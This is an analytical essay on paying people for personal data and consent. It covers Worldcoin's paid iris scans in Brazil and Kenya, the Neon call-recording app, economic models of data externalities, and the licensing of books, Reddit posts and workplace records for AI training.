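Some of the people who spoke to Ferreira and do Carmo under changed names had thought about the deal much more than others. Bruno, 26, pointed out that banks and phones already recognise faces and irises, and wanted to add to his cryptocurrency. His mother, Débora, saw a chance to start investing. Gisele wondered why anyone would pay for such data and looked into the project before going with her two daughters. "The truth is, most people do it for the money," she said. A resident of about 60 from Heliópolis, one of the city's largest favelas, also took part for the money but had no idea what the company did.

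Do Carmo visited the shop in Heliópolis. An employee led her towards the machine before she could raise her concerns, and told her that the data would help "improve the technology in the future". She refused the scan. If other customers got the same explanation, even philosophers who think consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand should doubt that those customers consented. Bruno and Gisele took the same money but seem to have understood much more.

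The payment of 600 reais was large for a poor seller, at about two fifths of Brazil's monthly minimum wage. The company paid part of it just after the scan and the rest monthly over a year, in tokens whose price kept changing, and users could withdraw money only once a month. Sellers therefore did not know how much they would eventually earn when they had their irises scanned, which took seconds.

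### Brazil's ban on the payment

The ANPD opened an inquiry in November 2024, and its ban took effect on 25 January 2025. The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman* reports that the authority was especially worried about people whose vulnerability made the payment more likely to sway them. The company appealed on 27 January, which suspended the ban until the authority's board rejected the appeal on 10 February. All four directors voted to reject it, according to ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025).

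Director Miriam Wimmer wrote the board's reasons, which a fellow director quotes at length in a later decision, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025). Brazilian law, like the GDPR, requires consent to be free and informed. Wimmer argued that the payment was often people's main or only reason for agreeing, and that they gave little or no thought to the risks or even the purpose of the scan. She wrote that some felt compelled to agree because they had urgent needs, and that greater financial pressure made a person's decision less free. Many also seemed not to know that the company was creating a global digital identity for them, which Wimmer took as further evidence that they had consented only for the money.

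These claims support the ban to different degrees. That people took part for the money is weak evidence against their consent, since most people wouldn't do their jobs for free. If they didn't know what the scan was for, their consent was defective, but it would have been just as defective without a payment, and the remedy is a better explanation. Financial need is a more serious concern, but on Millum and Garnett's account, someone who sells because all her alternatives are unacceptable still gives valid consent, and the buyer should pay her more, whereas the ANPD banned the payment altogether. The ANPD's best argument is therefore that the money distracted people from the risks, which is a claim about undue inducement that experiments can test.

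The company first argued that nobody had sold a scan. It insisted that "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens" took place when someone verified a World ID, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*. On this view, the tokens were a benefit of joining the network, which required a scan. The company then tried several times to keep some form of reward.

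| Decision in 2025 | What the company asked for | The board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | An end to the ban, or 45 more days to comply | No to both |
| 24 March | Permission to offer tokens through a separate app, and to rely on fraud prevention instead of consent | No, with a fine of R$50,000 a day if it went ahead |
| August | Approval for a scheme that rewarded users only when friends they invited had a scan | No |

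*The company's requests to the ANPD.*

Under the March proposal, staff at the scanning shops would no longer help people claim tokens, and users would have to install a separate app to get them. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, replied that the authority had ordered an end to the payment, but the company had only put a "layer of distance" between the payment and the scan. The company also wanted to replace consent with a legal ground that covers fraud prevention and security. Miola noted that the data, purpose and process were unchanged, and that the company had called consent the most protective basis for users. The switch looked to the board like a way around the ban.

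The referral scheme was harder to judge. A person would get nothing for her own scan, but after 24 hours she could invite friends and earn tokens if they completed theirs. The ANPD's technical staff thought this broke the direct link between scan and payment. The board disagreed, because people would still earn tokens only when somebody gave biometric data. The staff were right that the scheme gave a person less reason to agree to her own scan. But she would still need a scan before she could earn anything, and her friends would then hear about the Orb from someone who would earn tokens only if they agreed to be scanned.

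All these decisions were precautionary. Miola stressed that the authority was still examining whether the consent was valid and could change its position. Sabbat stressed that the authority had never prohibited the scans themselves. Even so, the company had stopped operating in Brazil by the time it proposed the referral scheme. It may have expected few people to come without the tokens, although uncertainty about the law could also explain why it stopped.

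*CPI da Íris aprova relatório final e aponta irregularidades em coletas* (Correio da Manhã, 2026) reports that a São Paulo city council inquiry unanimously approved a report that found irregularities. In July 2026, state prosecutors used the report to sue Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business. They want a permanent ban on paid iris scans, the irreversible deletion of the data and at least R$240 million in collective damages. *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Tools for Humanity sought out poor people near metro stations and public service centres, and kept offering benefits inside its app after the ANPD's ban. Divided among 400,000 people, the R$240 million would come to R$600 each, about what a typical seller received.

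Tools for Humanity says it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilians. Amazon's Brazilian company says it couldn't identify the accounts the council had investigated.

### The Kenyan judgment

In 2023, thousands of people gathered at a conference centre in Nairobi, Kenya, to have World scan their eyes for a promised 7,000 shillings (about $50), according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. The government halted the scans within days. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, reports that the country's data protection commissioner found Tools for Humanity liable that September for breaching the right to privacy.

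Civil society groups led by the Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights, also went to the High Court of Kenya. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled for them on 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*. She found that the World companies had begun collecting biometric data without registering, had not properly assessed the privacy risks and had defied the commissioner's instructions to restrict their work. Each of these failings would have been a problem even if nobody had received a token.

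Aburili held that the payments raised concerns about whether people had agreed voluntarily, and that their consent was neither free, specific nor informed. The disclosures were vague, and Orb operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. When an operator accepts the terms for someone, that person has not authorised anything, however much she was paid or wanted the money. The judge said that "there was financial inducement" where the law required informed consent, according to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*.

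The Brazilian ban depends mainly on the argument that payment undermines consent. The Kenyan court would probably have ruled the same way without that argument, so its judgment is weaker evidence that payment alone makes consent invalid. But the Kenyan remedy went further. According to the Katiba Institute, the court prohibited the companies from collecting biometric data without an adequate risk assessment or by offering cryptocurrency for consent. It also ordered them to delete the data they had collected unlawfully within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision. The institute later welcomed the deletion. The ANPD's ban in Brazil protected people who hadn't yet been scanned but didn't remove the data of the 400,000 who had.

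### Whether money makes people ignore risks

If payment undermines people's judgement as Wimmer described, larger payments should make them give less weight to danger. Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*. In two real medical studies, one on quitting smoking and one on a programme to get patients walking, they randomly varied how much they offered each patient for taking part.

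| Study | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking (654 patients) | 21.8% | 35.9% for $200 | 47.1% for $500 |
| Walking (642 patients) | 45.4% | 48.1% for $100 | 43.0% for $300 |

*Share of patients who agreed to join.*

In the smoking study, $500 more than doubled the share who agreed. This shows that the money influenced people, but not that it distorted their judgement. To check for distortion, the researchers asked patients how risky the study seemed to them. Roughly, their test amounts to estimating

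log odds of joining = a + b × payment + c × risk + d × (payment × risk),

where b is the pull of the money and c, which should be negative, is how strongly risk puts people off. If large payments make people disregard risk, d should be positive, because a given risk would then deter well-paid patients less than unpaid ones. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence of this in either study, and their data were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

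They ran the same kind of test with income instead of risk, to see whether payments mainly drew in poor people, and again found no sign that they did. Patients offered more money also didn't spend significantly less time on the risk section of the consent form or understand the study less well.

These results count against the ANPD's inference from "the payment influenced people" to "the payment interfered with their consent". But the patients had decent information, since an ethics board had approved each study and staff had explained it. The test shows whether money changes how much weight people give the risks they perceive, but not whether they perceive the right ones. In Heliópolis, where an employee offered do Carmo a single vague sentence, a seller could have carefully weighed the risks she perceived and still been badly wrong about what the risks were.

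Higher payments might also change what information people look for. The economist Sandro Ambuehl studied this in *An Experimental Test of Whether Financial Incentives Constitute Undue Inducement in Decision-Making* (2024), which reports two experiments with 671 and 406 participants. In one, participants were offered either $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, they chose between a video about why they might want to eat insects and one about why they might not. People offered $30 were more likely to choose the encouraging video.

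That can be sensible, even though it sounds like self-deception. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely not to mind eating a cricket at all or to hate it as much as losing $40. Her expected cost is $20, so without more information she should refuse to eat it for $3 but agree for $30. She can ask one of two friends who know how she'll react. The enthusiast always says "do it" when she won't mind, and half the time when she will hate it. The pessimist always says "don't" when she will hate it, and half the time when she won't mind.

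The higher payment rightly changes which advice could alter her decision. At $3, only the pessimist is worth asking. If he says "do it", she can be sure she won't mind, whereas a "do it" from the enthusiast still leaves a one in three chance of losing $40. At $30, she should ask only the enthusiast, because if he says "don't", she can be sure she'll hate it and should refuse. A "don't" from the pessimist leaves an expected cost of about $27, so she should still take the $30.

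Ambuehl makes this point with a formal model and also checks whether participants' choices left them worse off. A substantial minority made bad decisions, but higher payments didn't magnify these in a way that would justify capping payments. This finding is clearer evidence against a cap than against the Brazilian rule, which allows no payment at all.

A related experiment gives regulators more reason to worry. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart found that payments disproportionately attract people who find it harder to learn about what they're agreeing to. These people decide with less information and are more likely to regret the result. If 600 reais brings in many people like the Heliópolis resident, the average seller will be less informed than the average volunteer, even if the money doesn't impair anyone's judgement. Explanations should therefore become easier to understand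 as payments rise, but it isn't clear that World's did.

### The case against the ban

The ANPD banned payment for iris scans but still allowed Brazilians to be scanned without pay. People who would have gone anyway now take the same risk without receiving the 600 reais. Those who would have gone only for the money lose an option they preferred to the alternatives, and they remain as poor as before. The ban also overrides the decisions of people like Bruno and Gisele, who had considered the offer and wanted it. Its justification is especially uncomfortable for poor people, because it implies that their need makes them worse judges of their own interests.

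Defenders of the ban can reply that a scan is permanent. A person who takes a bad job can quit, but she can't replace her irises, and nobody knows what a copy of their pattern could be used for in twenty years. This is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't fully justify a ban on payment, since a free scan is just as permanent. Defenders also need to claim that payment brings in people who would otherwise have no reason to take the risk.

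Sellers also differ in how much they need the money. To a well-paid engineer, 600 reais is a pleasant extra, while a mother with an overdue electricity bill may see no real alternative to selling. The ANPD couldn't interview 400,000 people to find out how much each needed the money, so it had some reason to apply one rule to everyone while it investigated. But the rule doesn't help the mother pay her bill. The legal scholar Margaret Radin calls this a double bind: poverty pushes people to sell something personal when they are allowed to, but banning the sale takes away the income and leaves them poor.

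One milder remedy would have been to pay everyone who came to a shop and listened to a clear explanation, whether or not they then agreed to a scan. The payment couldn't push visitors to consent, and the company would be paying for the attention that Wimmer said was missing. But it would also have to pay many people who took the money and left, which is presumably why companies don't make such offers.

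### Privacy that should not be for sale

Some critics of paid scans would object even if every seller were rich and well informed. The philosopher and legal scholar Anita Allen argues in *Unpopular Privacy* (2011) that privacy, like liberty, is a foundational good that people need to live as free and equal citizens. Liberal societies don't let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that makes their choices worth respecting. Allen thinks the law may sometimes protect privacy in the same way, even for people who don't want it. She doesn't think all personal information warrants such protection, and she accepts that these laws are paternalistic and need a strong justification.

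Her argument doesn't depend on a defect in the seller's consent, so evidence like Halpern's can't refute it. But it is difficult to show that the argument covers iris scans. A person who has sold a scan can still think, vote and keep their home private, and millions of people unlock their phones with their faces for convenience. The comparison with slavery becomes more persuasive if a scan links everything a seller does online to one permanent identity. World says it has designed its system to prevent this, but a seller has no practical way to check.

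Allen's argument also seems to go further than the ANPD needed, because if iris data are too important to give up, free scans are objectionable too. The Brazilian rule fits better with what Radin calls market-inalienability, which applies to things that people may give away but not sell. Most countries treat kidneys this way. One reason for such a rule is that a donor, unlike a seller, has to care about the purpose of the gift. Someone who got a World ID without being paid, for example, would probably have wanted one.

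A more practical reason to limit sales is that they affect people who refuse. Each paid scan makes the network more useful to companies that want to check who is human, and as more companies require a World ID, it becomes harder to live without one. Torpey reports that World has begun offering to place Orbs in the offices of companies that use its checks for Zoom calls. An employee whose boss asks her to have her eyes scanned may get no tokens, and if she fears for her job, she will find it harder to refuse than someone who walked past a shop in São Paulo.

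## Neon, the app that pays for recorded phone calls

In September 2025, an app called Neon began offering people money to record their phone calls. World gave tokens to each person whose iris scan it bought, but a phone call involves at least two people, and Neon made its offer to one of them.

Neon sells recordings to companies that train AI models. At launch it paid 30 cents a minute for calls between two of its users and 15 cents for calls to anyone else, up to $30 a day. It told people that phone companies were already profiting from their data and that users deserved "a cut". 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls hits #2* reports that the app ranked 476th among social apps in Apple's US store on 18 September. Within about a week it was second in that category and sixth among all apps.

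### What the caller agreed to

Suppose the woman with the chatbot installs Neon and calls her sister, who has never heard of it, for ten minutes. The woman earns $1.50 and her sister earns nothing. If her sister also had the app, Neon would pay each of them $3, according to heise online's *For AI training*. The total for the same ten minutes would rise from $1.50 to $6. Most of that $6 is for what the sisters produce together, presumably because a model learns more about conversation from hearing how two people answer and interrupt each other.

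The woman has at least accepted Neon's terms. According to heise online, they give Neon an exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Neon may sell the recordings, perform them in public and make new works from them in any medium. She may not license the same calls to anyone else, and she waives any claim over what Neon's customers generate from them. She is liable if something she says on the phone infringes another person's rights. Disputes go to arbitration unless she posts a letter to an address in New York within 30 days.

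Neon was more open than most companies that collect data, because selling data was the point of the app. Users could hardly miss that AI companies would train on their voices. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) quotes the company as saying it would sell the data to AI companies for developing, training and testing their models. But the licence allows much more than that. Users have probably consented to the training but not to a radio play made from their calls, which the licence also allows.

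The "irrevocable" license in Neon's terms is also hard to justify. Labs can't easily remove a recording from a model they have already trained, but Neon could stop selling the recording to new customers when a user changes her mind. The terms let Neon keep selling it, and license it to several labs without paying her again.

She couldn't have found out who would get the recordings, because Neon had apparently not sold any at launch. Neon said in March 2026 that it made its first deal in January. Users in September were agreeing to let Neon sell their recordings to any buyer it later found, and Neon, unlike Verb, gave them no way to exclude any buyers.

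### What half a call gives away

The sister has not accepted any terms. Like the friends whom MIT students named in exchange for pizza, she is part of a deal that someone else made. Neon responded that it recorded only its own user's side of the call unless both people had the app.

This design has an obvious legal purpose. US federal law generally allows people to record a call if one participant agrees, but about a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement. In 9to5Mac's *Neon app to sell your audio calls says it will return*, the lawyer David Hoppe warns that a Californian who records a friend without telling her breaks the state's penal code, and that the friend can sue. California law sets damages of at least $5,000 per violation, far more than a $1.50 payment from Neon. Recording only the caller's voice probably avoids these laws, and Infopackets' *App Pays Users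 to Record Their Voice Calls* reports that some legal experts think Neon chose this approach for that reason.

Another lawyer, Peter Jackson, was not sure that Neon worked as described. He told TechCrunch, the news site that first drew attention to the app, that Neon's phrase "one-sided transcripts" might mean that it recorded whole calls and then cut out the other person's words. He offered no proof. If he was right, deleting the sister's half afterwards would not help much, because Neon would already have recorded her without her consent.

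Even a truly one-sided recording can reveal a lot about the other person. For example, the woman might say, "Twelve thousand? And the bank doesn't know you've lost your job?" Neon said its software filtered out names, numbers and other personal details. It might remove the sum, but detecting that the job loss was also a secret would require analysing the conversation. Recording only one side protects the sister's voice, which could identify her and which fraudsters could imitate, but it gives much less protection to what she said.

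American courts are still working out how recording laws apply to companies that use the recordings for AI. In November 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss a claim under California's Invasion of Privacy Act against Invoca, whose software records consumers' calls to a business (Holland & Knight, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) discusses a class action filed in July 2026 against Granola, which makes note-taking software for meetings. The plaintiffs allege that Granola trains AI on what it captures by default, and the company acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't extract data from a finished model. Neither case involves Neon, but a note-taking company can at least argue that it records a meeting to serve one of the participants. That argument is harder to make for a company whose business is selling the recordings.

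### The security fault

On 25 September, about a week after the app took off, TechCrunch reporters found that they could access other users' calls. According to heise online's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything*, when the app loaded a recording, it received the web address of the audio file, and anyone could read that address with a common tool for inspecting network traffic. The file had no password protection, and the reporters could get other people's most recent recordings by slightly changing the address.

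They could also see transcripts, the phone numbers at both ends and how much each call had earned. The sister's number was exposed even if Neon hadn't recorded her side of the call. Because Neon paid 15 cents a minute, anyone who saw the payment could work out how long she had talked.

Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down the same day. He told users that the app was pausing to add security but not that others could have heard their calls, according to Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*. While the app was down, users couldn't withdraw their earnings. heise online points out that the exposure may not have breached the contract, because users had given Neon the right to make their recordings public, though surely none of them thought they were agreeing to this kind of exposure.

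The transcripts also showed that some users had apparently secretly recorded people around them to earn more. Payment by the minute rewards this, and the harm falls on the people recorded, not the user. The OECD's *Controversy Over Neon App Selling User Call Recordings for AI Training* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, blames the "unauthorized recording and selling of private calls". That fairly describes what happened to the people in the room, but not to the callers, who had authorised the sale of their own words, however carelessly.

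### The relaunch

Kiam admitted to Inc. magazine that Neon had not tested whether outsiders could break into its systems. Aiello (2026) reports in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* that the company had outside experts check its code line by line before it relaunched the app in early November. According to Kiam, the app soon climbed to third place in Apple's store.

In March 2026, Neon announced more than $25 million in new equity and credit. It had licensed over 400,000 hours of audio to five AI labs, made more than 100,000 payments to users and begun selling recordings of video calls. AppGoblin's *Neon* estimated that about 65,300 people used the app each month in February.

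Neon says it now records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user, which is the most important change for consent. The sister can refuse, and if she agrees she gets paid. This fixes the worst feature of the original offer. One reader of 9to5Mac had already suggested calling a friend for an hour a day and acting out invented situations, at $18 an hour each. That would raise even fewer consent problems, because both people would know about the recording and would reveal no real secrets.

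However, a user can consent to the app's terms without agreeing to sell a particular call. According to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*, at launch a user who answered a call someone else made through the app was recorded whether or not she wanted that call included. Deleting the app did not stop this, so she had to close her account. Someone who signed up to sell chats about football might forget about the recording by the time a friend calls about a miscarriage. A spoken reminder at the start of each call would fix the problem, but it would make people talk less naturally.

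The new rule also gives users a reason to recruit the people they talk to, since they earn only on calls with other users. Neon pays a referral bonus as well. The sister may first hear about the app from someone who will make money if she joins, as in the referral scheme that Brazil's regulator rejected. She can say no, but that is harder when her own sister is asking than when she sees an advertisement.

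Neon's assurances about anonymity are also hard to assess. Neon Mobile promises in its App Store listing to "anonymize everything", but it discloses in the listing's privacy section that it may link users' content and sensitive information to their identity, and may use both to track them across other companies' apps and websites. The promise may cover only the recordings Neon sells, but users would have to guess that.

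### Why Joan sells for $5.75

Even if both sisters agree to sell a call, the buyer may learn about people who are not on it. Some of this information is gossip, but much of it is statistical inference. People who share traits a company can observe often share others it can't, so data about one person improve its guesses about similar people.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show that this kind of data externality can push the price of data far below the value its sellers place on their privacy. In their model, a platform tries to estimate something about each user. They measure the information leaked about a user by how much the platform's expected squared error falls. Every user dislikes these leaks, some more than others.

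A simplified version with two people shows how the price falls. Ruth and Joan are identical twins, and a company wants to know each one's risk of a disease. Knowing either risk exactly is worth $10 to the company. Ruth would mind the company knowing hers as much as losing $5, while Joan would mind as much as losing $30. Let ρ be the correlation between the two risks. If one twin sells her data, the company learns a share ρ² of what there is to know about the other. A twin who values her privacy at v dollars then has only the rest left to protect, so she will sell for anything above

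v × (1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.9, then ρ² is 0.81, and 19% of her privacy is left.

| | Lowest price if her twin refuses | Lowest price if her twin sells |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $5.00 | $0.95 |
| Joan | $30.00 | $5.70 |

*What each twin would accept for her data.*

The company offers Ruth $1 and Joan $5.75. If each twin expects the other to sell, both accept. Joan accepts $5.75 for privacy she values at $30 because refusing would protect only $5.70 worth of it if Ruth sells. Counting the payments, Joan is $24.25 worse off than if the company had bought nothing, and Ruth is $4 worse off. The company gains $13.25, so the three together lose $15.

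The company pays Joan more than her own data are worth to it, since it already knows most of what they would reveal. The purchase still makes sense because each twin's sale lowers the other's price, and Joan's cuts Ruth's from $5 to $1.

Nobody deceived or threatened the twins, and each made a sensible choice given what she expected the other to do. Their consent could meet every condition for validity. But a company that took Joan's price as proof that she hardly cares about privacy would underestimate how much she values it by a factor of five.

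Neon's marketing relied on similar reasoning, which Malwarebytes sums up as the old adage that companies already know everything about you, so you might as well get paid. Someone who accepts 15 cents a minute for that reason is in Joan's position.

The model also gives reason to doubt that a competitive price is a fair one. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and can make matters worse, since a rival platform would be buying from the same twins. They show that closing a data market can leave people better off when those who care a lot about privacy resemble those who care little. A less drastic remedy is a trusted intermediary that alters the data before passing them on, so that they no longer reveal anything about people who refused to sell. To do this, the intermediary would need to know a good deal about those people.

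The bad outcome for the twins depends on what each expects the other to do. If each were sure the other would refuse, the offers of $1 and $5.75 would fail. Two twins can simply agree to refuse, but millions of strangers would need something like the data unions that Posner and Weyl propose.

The model fits Neon best if labs use the audio to predict things about individuals, such as their health or spending. If a lab instead uses 400,000 hours of calls to learn how Texans interrupt each other, it learns little about any Texan who didn't use the app. That person may even benefit if voice assistants start to understand her accent. The price of data for that kind of training is probably low mainly because one Texan's voice is a good substitute for another's.

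### Privacy as a public good

Joan is unlucky that Ruth cares less about privacy than she does. But in *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015), the legal scholars Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel argue that people can end up with too little privacy even if they all value it equally. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Fairfield and Engel think privacy is partly like this, because anyone who is careless with her own data also exposes other people.

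Suppose ten friends share a group chat, and a company offers each of them $3 for a copy of her part of it. Each sale reveals a little more about the whole group, which costs every member $1, including the seller. Selling therefore leaves a friend $2 better off than not selling, whatever the others do. But if all ten sell, each earns $3 and loses $10, so they would all have been better off with a rule against selling.

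Fairfield and Engel are more optimistic, because people in laboratory experiments on public goods contribute more than narrow self-interest would predict, especially when they can talk to each other and punish those who take advantage. Friends could therefore protect a group chat fairly well by agreeing not to sell it and being angry with anyone who did, but only if they could find out about the sale. Under Neon's original offer, the sister could not tell that the woman was earning 15 cents a minute while they talked. Malwarebytes advised users, for legal reasons, to warn the other person. A warning would also have let the sister object or wait to share the news about her job.

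### Whose conversation it is

The woman might reply that it was her conversation too. She needs nobody's permission to tell a colleague what her sister said, to write it in a diary or to publish it in a memoir. If she may tell the story for free, it is not obvious why she may not sell it for $1.50. A general rule that people must get consent from everyone they talk about would also do a lot of harm, for example by letting a violent husband forbid his wife to describe their marriage.

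This is a good argument for letting her tell the story, but a recording contains more. When she retells a conversation, she chooses what to include, her listener knows she may have got it wrong, and her sister can dispute it. A recording contains her sister's exact words and voice, and strangers can copy it for as long as anyone keeps it. Copyright law makes a similar distinction for letters. The recipient owns the paper and can tell people what the letter said, but the writer generally keeps the right to publish the text.

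People seem to care about this difference. IBTimes UK's *AI Dating Nightmare* (2026) reports that a hedge fund manager secretly recorded women on dates and gave the conversations to the chatbot Claude, and that the women were furious. They would presumably have expected him to describe the dates to his friends. Nobody paid him for the recordings, so money was not what made them angry.

The right to discuss one's own conversations therefore doesn't include a right to sell the other person's half, which requires that person's consent. It does cover selling most of what the woman says herself. If she sells a call in which her sister chatted about the weather, her sister has little to complain about. If the woman lets slip that her sister has lost her job, she betrays a confidence, as she would by telling a neighbour. But here she is also paid for the recording and can't know who will hear it.

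The objection is most convincing when the link between two people is only statistical. Joan can't reasonably claim a veto over Ruth's medical data just because they are twins, or Ruth would need her permission to join a medical study. But Joan can reasonably ask for legal limits on what companies do with their guesses about her. For example, a 2008 US law bars health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them, including the results of their relatives' tests. It protects Joan from those uses whether or not Ruth sells her data.

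## Licensing of books and workplace records to AI companies

Neon pays at least one of the people on a call, but many larger sales of training data pay nothing to the people who wrote the material, because the buyer deals with an organisation that already holds it, such as a publisher, a website or an employer. These sales can bring in millions of dollars, so the writers often object less to the size of the payment than to someone else agreeing to the sale and keeping the money.

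| Material | Could the writers refuse? | What the writers received |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books, 2024 | Yes, title by title | $2,500 a title |
| Taylor & Francis research, 2024 | No, according to its authors | Any royalties due under existing contracts |
| Reddit posts, 2024 | Only by not posting | Nothing |
| Spirit Airlines emails and chats, 2026 | No, though a union won limits | Nothing |
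| Books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries, settled in 2025 | Not before the copying | About $3,000 a title before legal fees, often shared with the publisher |

*Who had a say and who got paid in five cases.*

### An offer that authors could refuse

In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors whether an AI company could train on their older nonfiction books. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), the company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split equally between the author and HarperCollins. The author's half did not count against her royalties. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, though Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft. Authors who agreed signed an addendum that covered only this deal, so HarperCollins gained no general right to license their books for AI.

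According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the buyer also agreed to limit what its models could reproduce to 200 consecutive words and 5% of a book's text, and not to take text from piracy websites.

This offer came close to meeting the conditions of valid consent. An author knew the purpose, the price and the term, and the publisher left her book out unless she said yes. If she refused, she lost only the fee. The main gap was that the offer did not name the buyer, which would matter to an author who is happy to help one AI company but strongly objects to another.

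The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith refused the offer and published it. Literary Hub quotes the offer's statement that "several hundred authors" had already agreed to the terms, so they could not be negotiated individually. Kibblesmith would have received $1,250 after sharing the fee with his illustrator. He said he would probably do it for a billion dollars, since the technology was meant to put him out of work.

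People can validly consent to fixed terms, as they do when they buy a train ticket. The mention of several hundred other authors put mild pressure on Kibblesmith, and it is weak evidence of what authors in general wanted. The Guild says that HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors, and the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) counts over 150 in Australia alone, but neither gives the share who accepted.

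The Guild praised HarperCollins for asking for authors' consent but considered the split unfair. It argued that the right to license AI training belongs to the author, so the publisher should keep no more than an agent would, plus the cost of any extra work such as preparing files. Agents usually take 15%, which would leave the author up to $4,250 instead of $2,500.

Some authors may have accepted because they assumed that AI companies had already copied their books. Like Joan, they would then have had little left to protect by refusing.

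### Academics who learned of a deal by word of mouth

The academic publisher Taylor & Francis licensed content to Microsoft without asking its authors. In May 2024 its parent company, Informa, announced that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million for initial access, with further payments from 2025 to 2027. Authors told The Bookseller that nobody had informed them, and that they had no chance to opt out and would get no extra payment. Ruth Alison Clemens, a lecturer in English literature, heard about the deal by word of mouth. The publisher said it was protecting authors' right to royalties under their contracts, but declined to comment on whether they could opt out.

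A publisher in this position can reply that the authors gave up their rights long ago and have no say in how their work is now used. Academic contracts often do transfer those rights. *From Course Packs to AI* (Kohn and McKinnon, 2026) examined 16 journal agreements from 15 publishers. More than two thirds of the publishers required authors to give up their copyright unless the authors paid a fee, and some agreements let the publisher put articles into AI products without telling the authors. *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships* (West, 2026) reports the opposing argument that older contracts don't cover AI training because nobody had it in mind when negotiating them.

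Even if the publishers are right that the law lets them license a book for AI training, its author may not have consented to that use. A historian who signed a standard contract in 1998 did not authorise the training of a chatbot, because she could not have understood the contract to cover it, so her publisher can't present the licence as her choice.

Her complaint is less serious than that of someone whose private messages a company sells, because she wrote the book for strangers to read and training on it exposes nothing she wanted to keep private. She may care more about credit, because academics depend on citations for jobs and promotion, and a chatbot can repeat her finding without naming her. Informa said its agreement with Microsoft recognised the importance of detailed citations.

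It is practical for publishers to ask authors for permission. Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors to ask them to opt in, according to a report that West cites. Income from AI licences could also help pay for contacting authors. Hershberger (2026), in *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply*, reports that Wiley, another academic publisher, earned $49 million from these licences in its 2026 financial year, up from $23 million two years earlier.

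### Eighty-two cents per Reddit user

Reddit hosts discussions that its users write and that unpaid volunteers moderate. In early 2024 it agreed to license its content to Google for a reported $60 million a year, and it told investors that its data licensing contracts would bring in at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media. Reddit then had 73.1 million daily users, as Fortune (2024) reported from the same filing. If it had passed on Google's whole fee in equal shares, each would have received

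$60,000,000 ÷ 73,100,000 ≈ $0.82 a year.

More recent figures are similar. Reddit's revenue was $895 million in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026). Advertising brought in $847 million of that, and the site had 130.3 million daily users (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The remaining $48 million, which includes data licensing, comes to about 37 cents per daily user for the quarter, compared with $6.50 from advertising.

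By this calculation, sharing the fee would change little for a typical user. Equal shares would be an odd way to divide the money, though, because many daily users only read, and many people who wrote useful posts years ago have left. Someone who has answered thousands of questions about plumbing contributed far more than 82 cents' worth, while most people contributed less.

Even if paying users 82 cents each would be more trouble than it was worth, that doesn't show that Reddit had no need to ask them. A setting that let people keep their posts out of AI licences would cost little. Reddit instead relied on its terms of service, which give it a permanent, transferable licence to whatever users post. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) argues that such broad terms can't produce real consent. That seems right for a woman who described her eating disorder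 in a support group under a false name in 2012. She knew strangers would read the post, but she had no reason to think a company would sell it as training material.

Ajmani and colleagues also say that moderators closed 8,000 of Reddit's forums to the public to protest its data deals with AI companies. The 2023 protest is weaker evidence about AI than this suggests, because many moderators were angry mainly that Reddit's new charges for access to its data would end independent apps they relied on.

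### Brokers who want company emails

AI developers want models that can do office work, and public writing is no longer enough to train them. In November 2026 WIRED reported that data brokers were offering to sell companies' internal documents, emails, chat messages and support tickets to AI labs (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). The pitches WIRED saw mentioned one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one email suggested a possible $2 million. One person involved predicted that such sales would become a more common source of company income than advertising.

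Failed companies are already selling their workplace records to AI companies. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, arranged nearly 100 such sales in a year for $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to TechSpot, citing Forbes. SimpleClosure's chief executive described "a feeling of a gold rush". The records show how colleagues divide up work and settle disagreements, which a model can't easily learn from finished reports.

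For a company with 200 employees, $350,000 is $1,750 per employee and $1.8 million is $9,000. These payments are not small, but the employees have no automatic claim to them. The woman who discussed her marriage with a chatbot could turn down $5 for those conversations and then find that her employer had sold the messages in which she told a colleague about the marriage.

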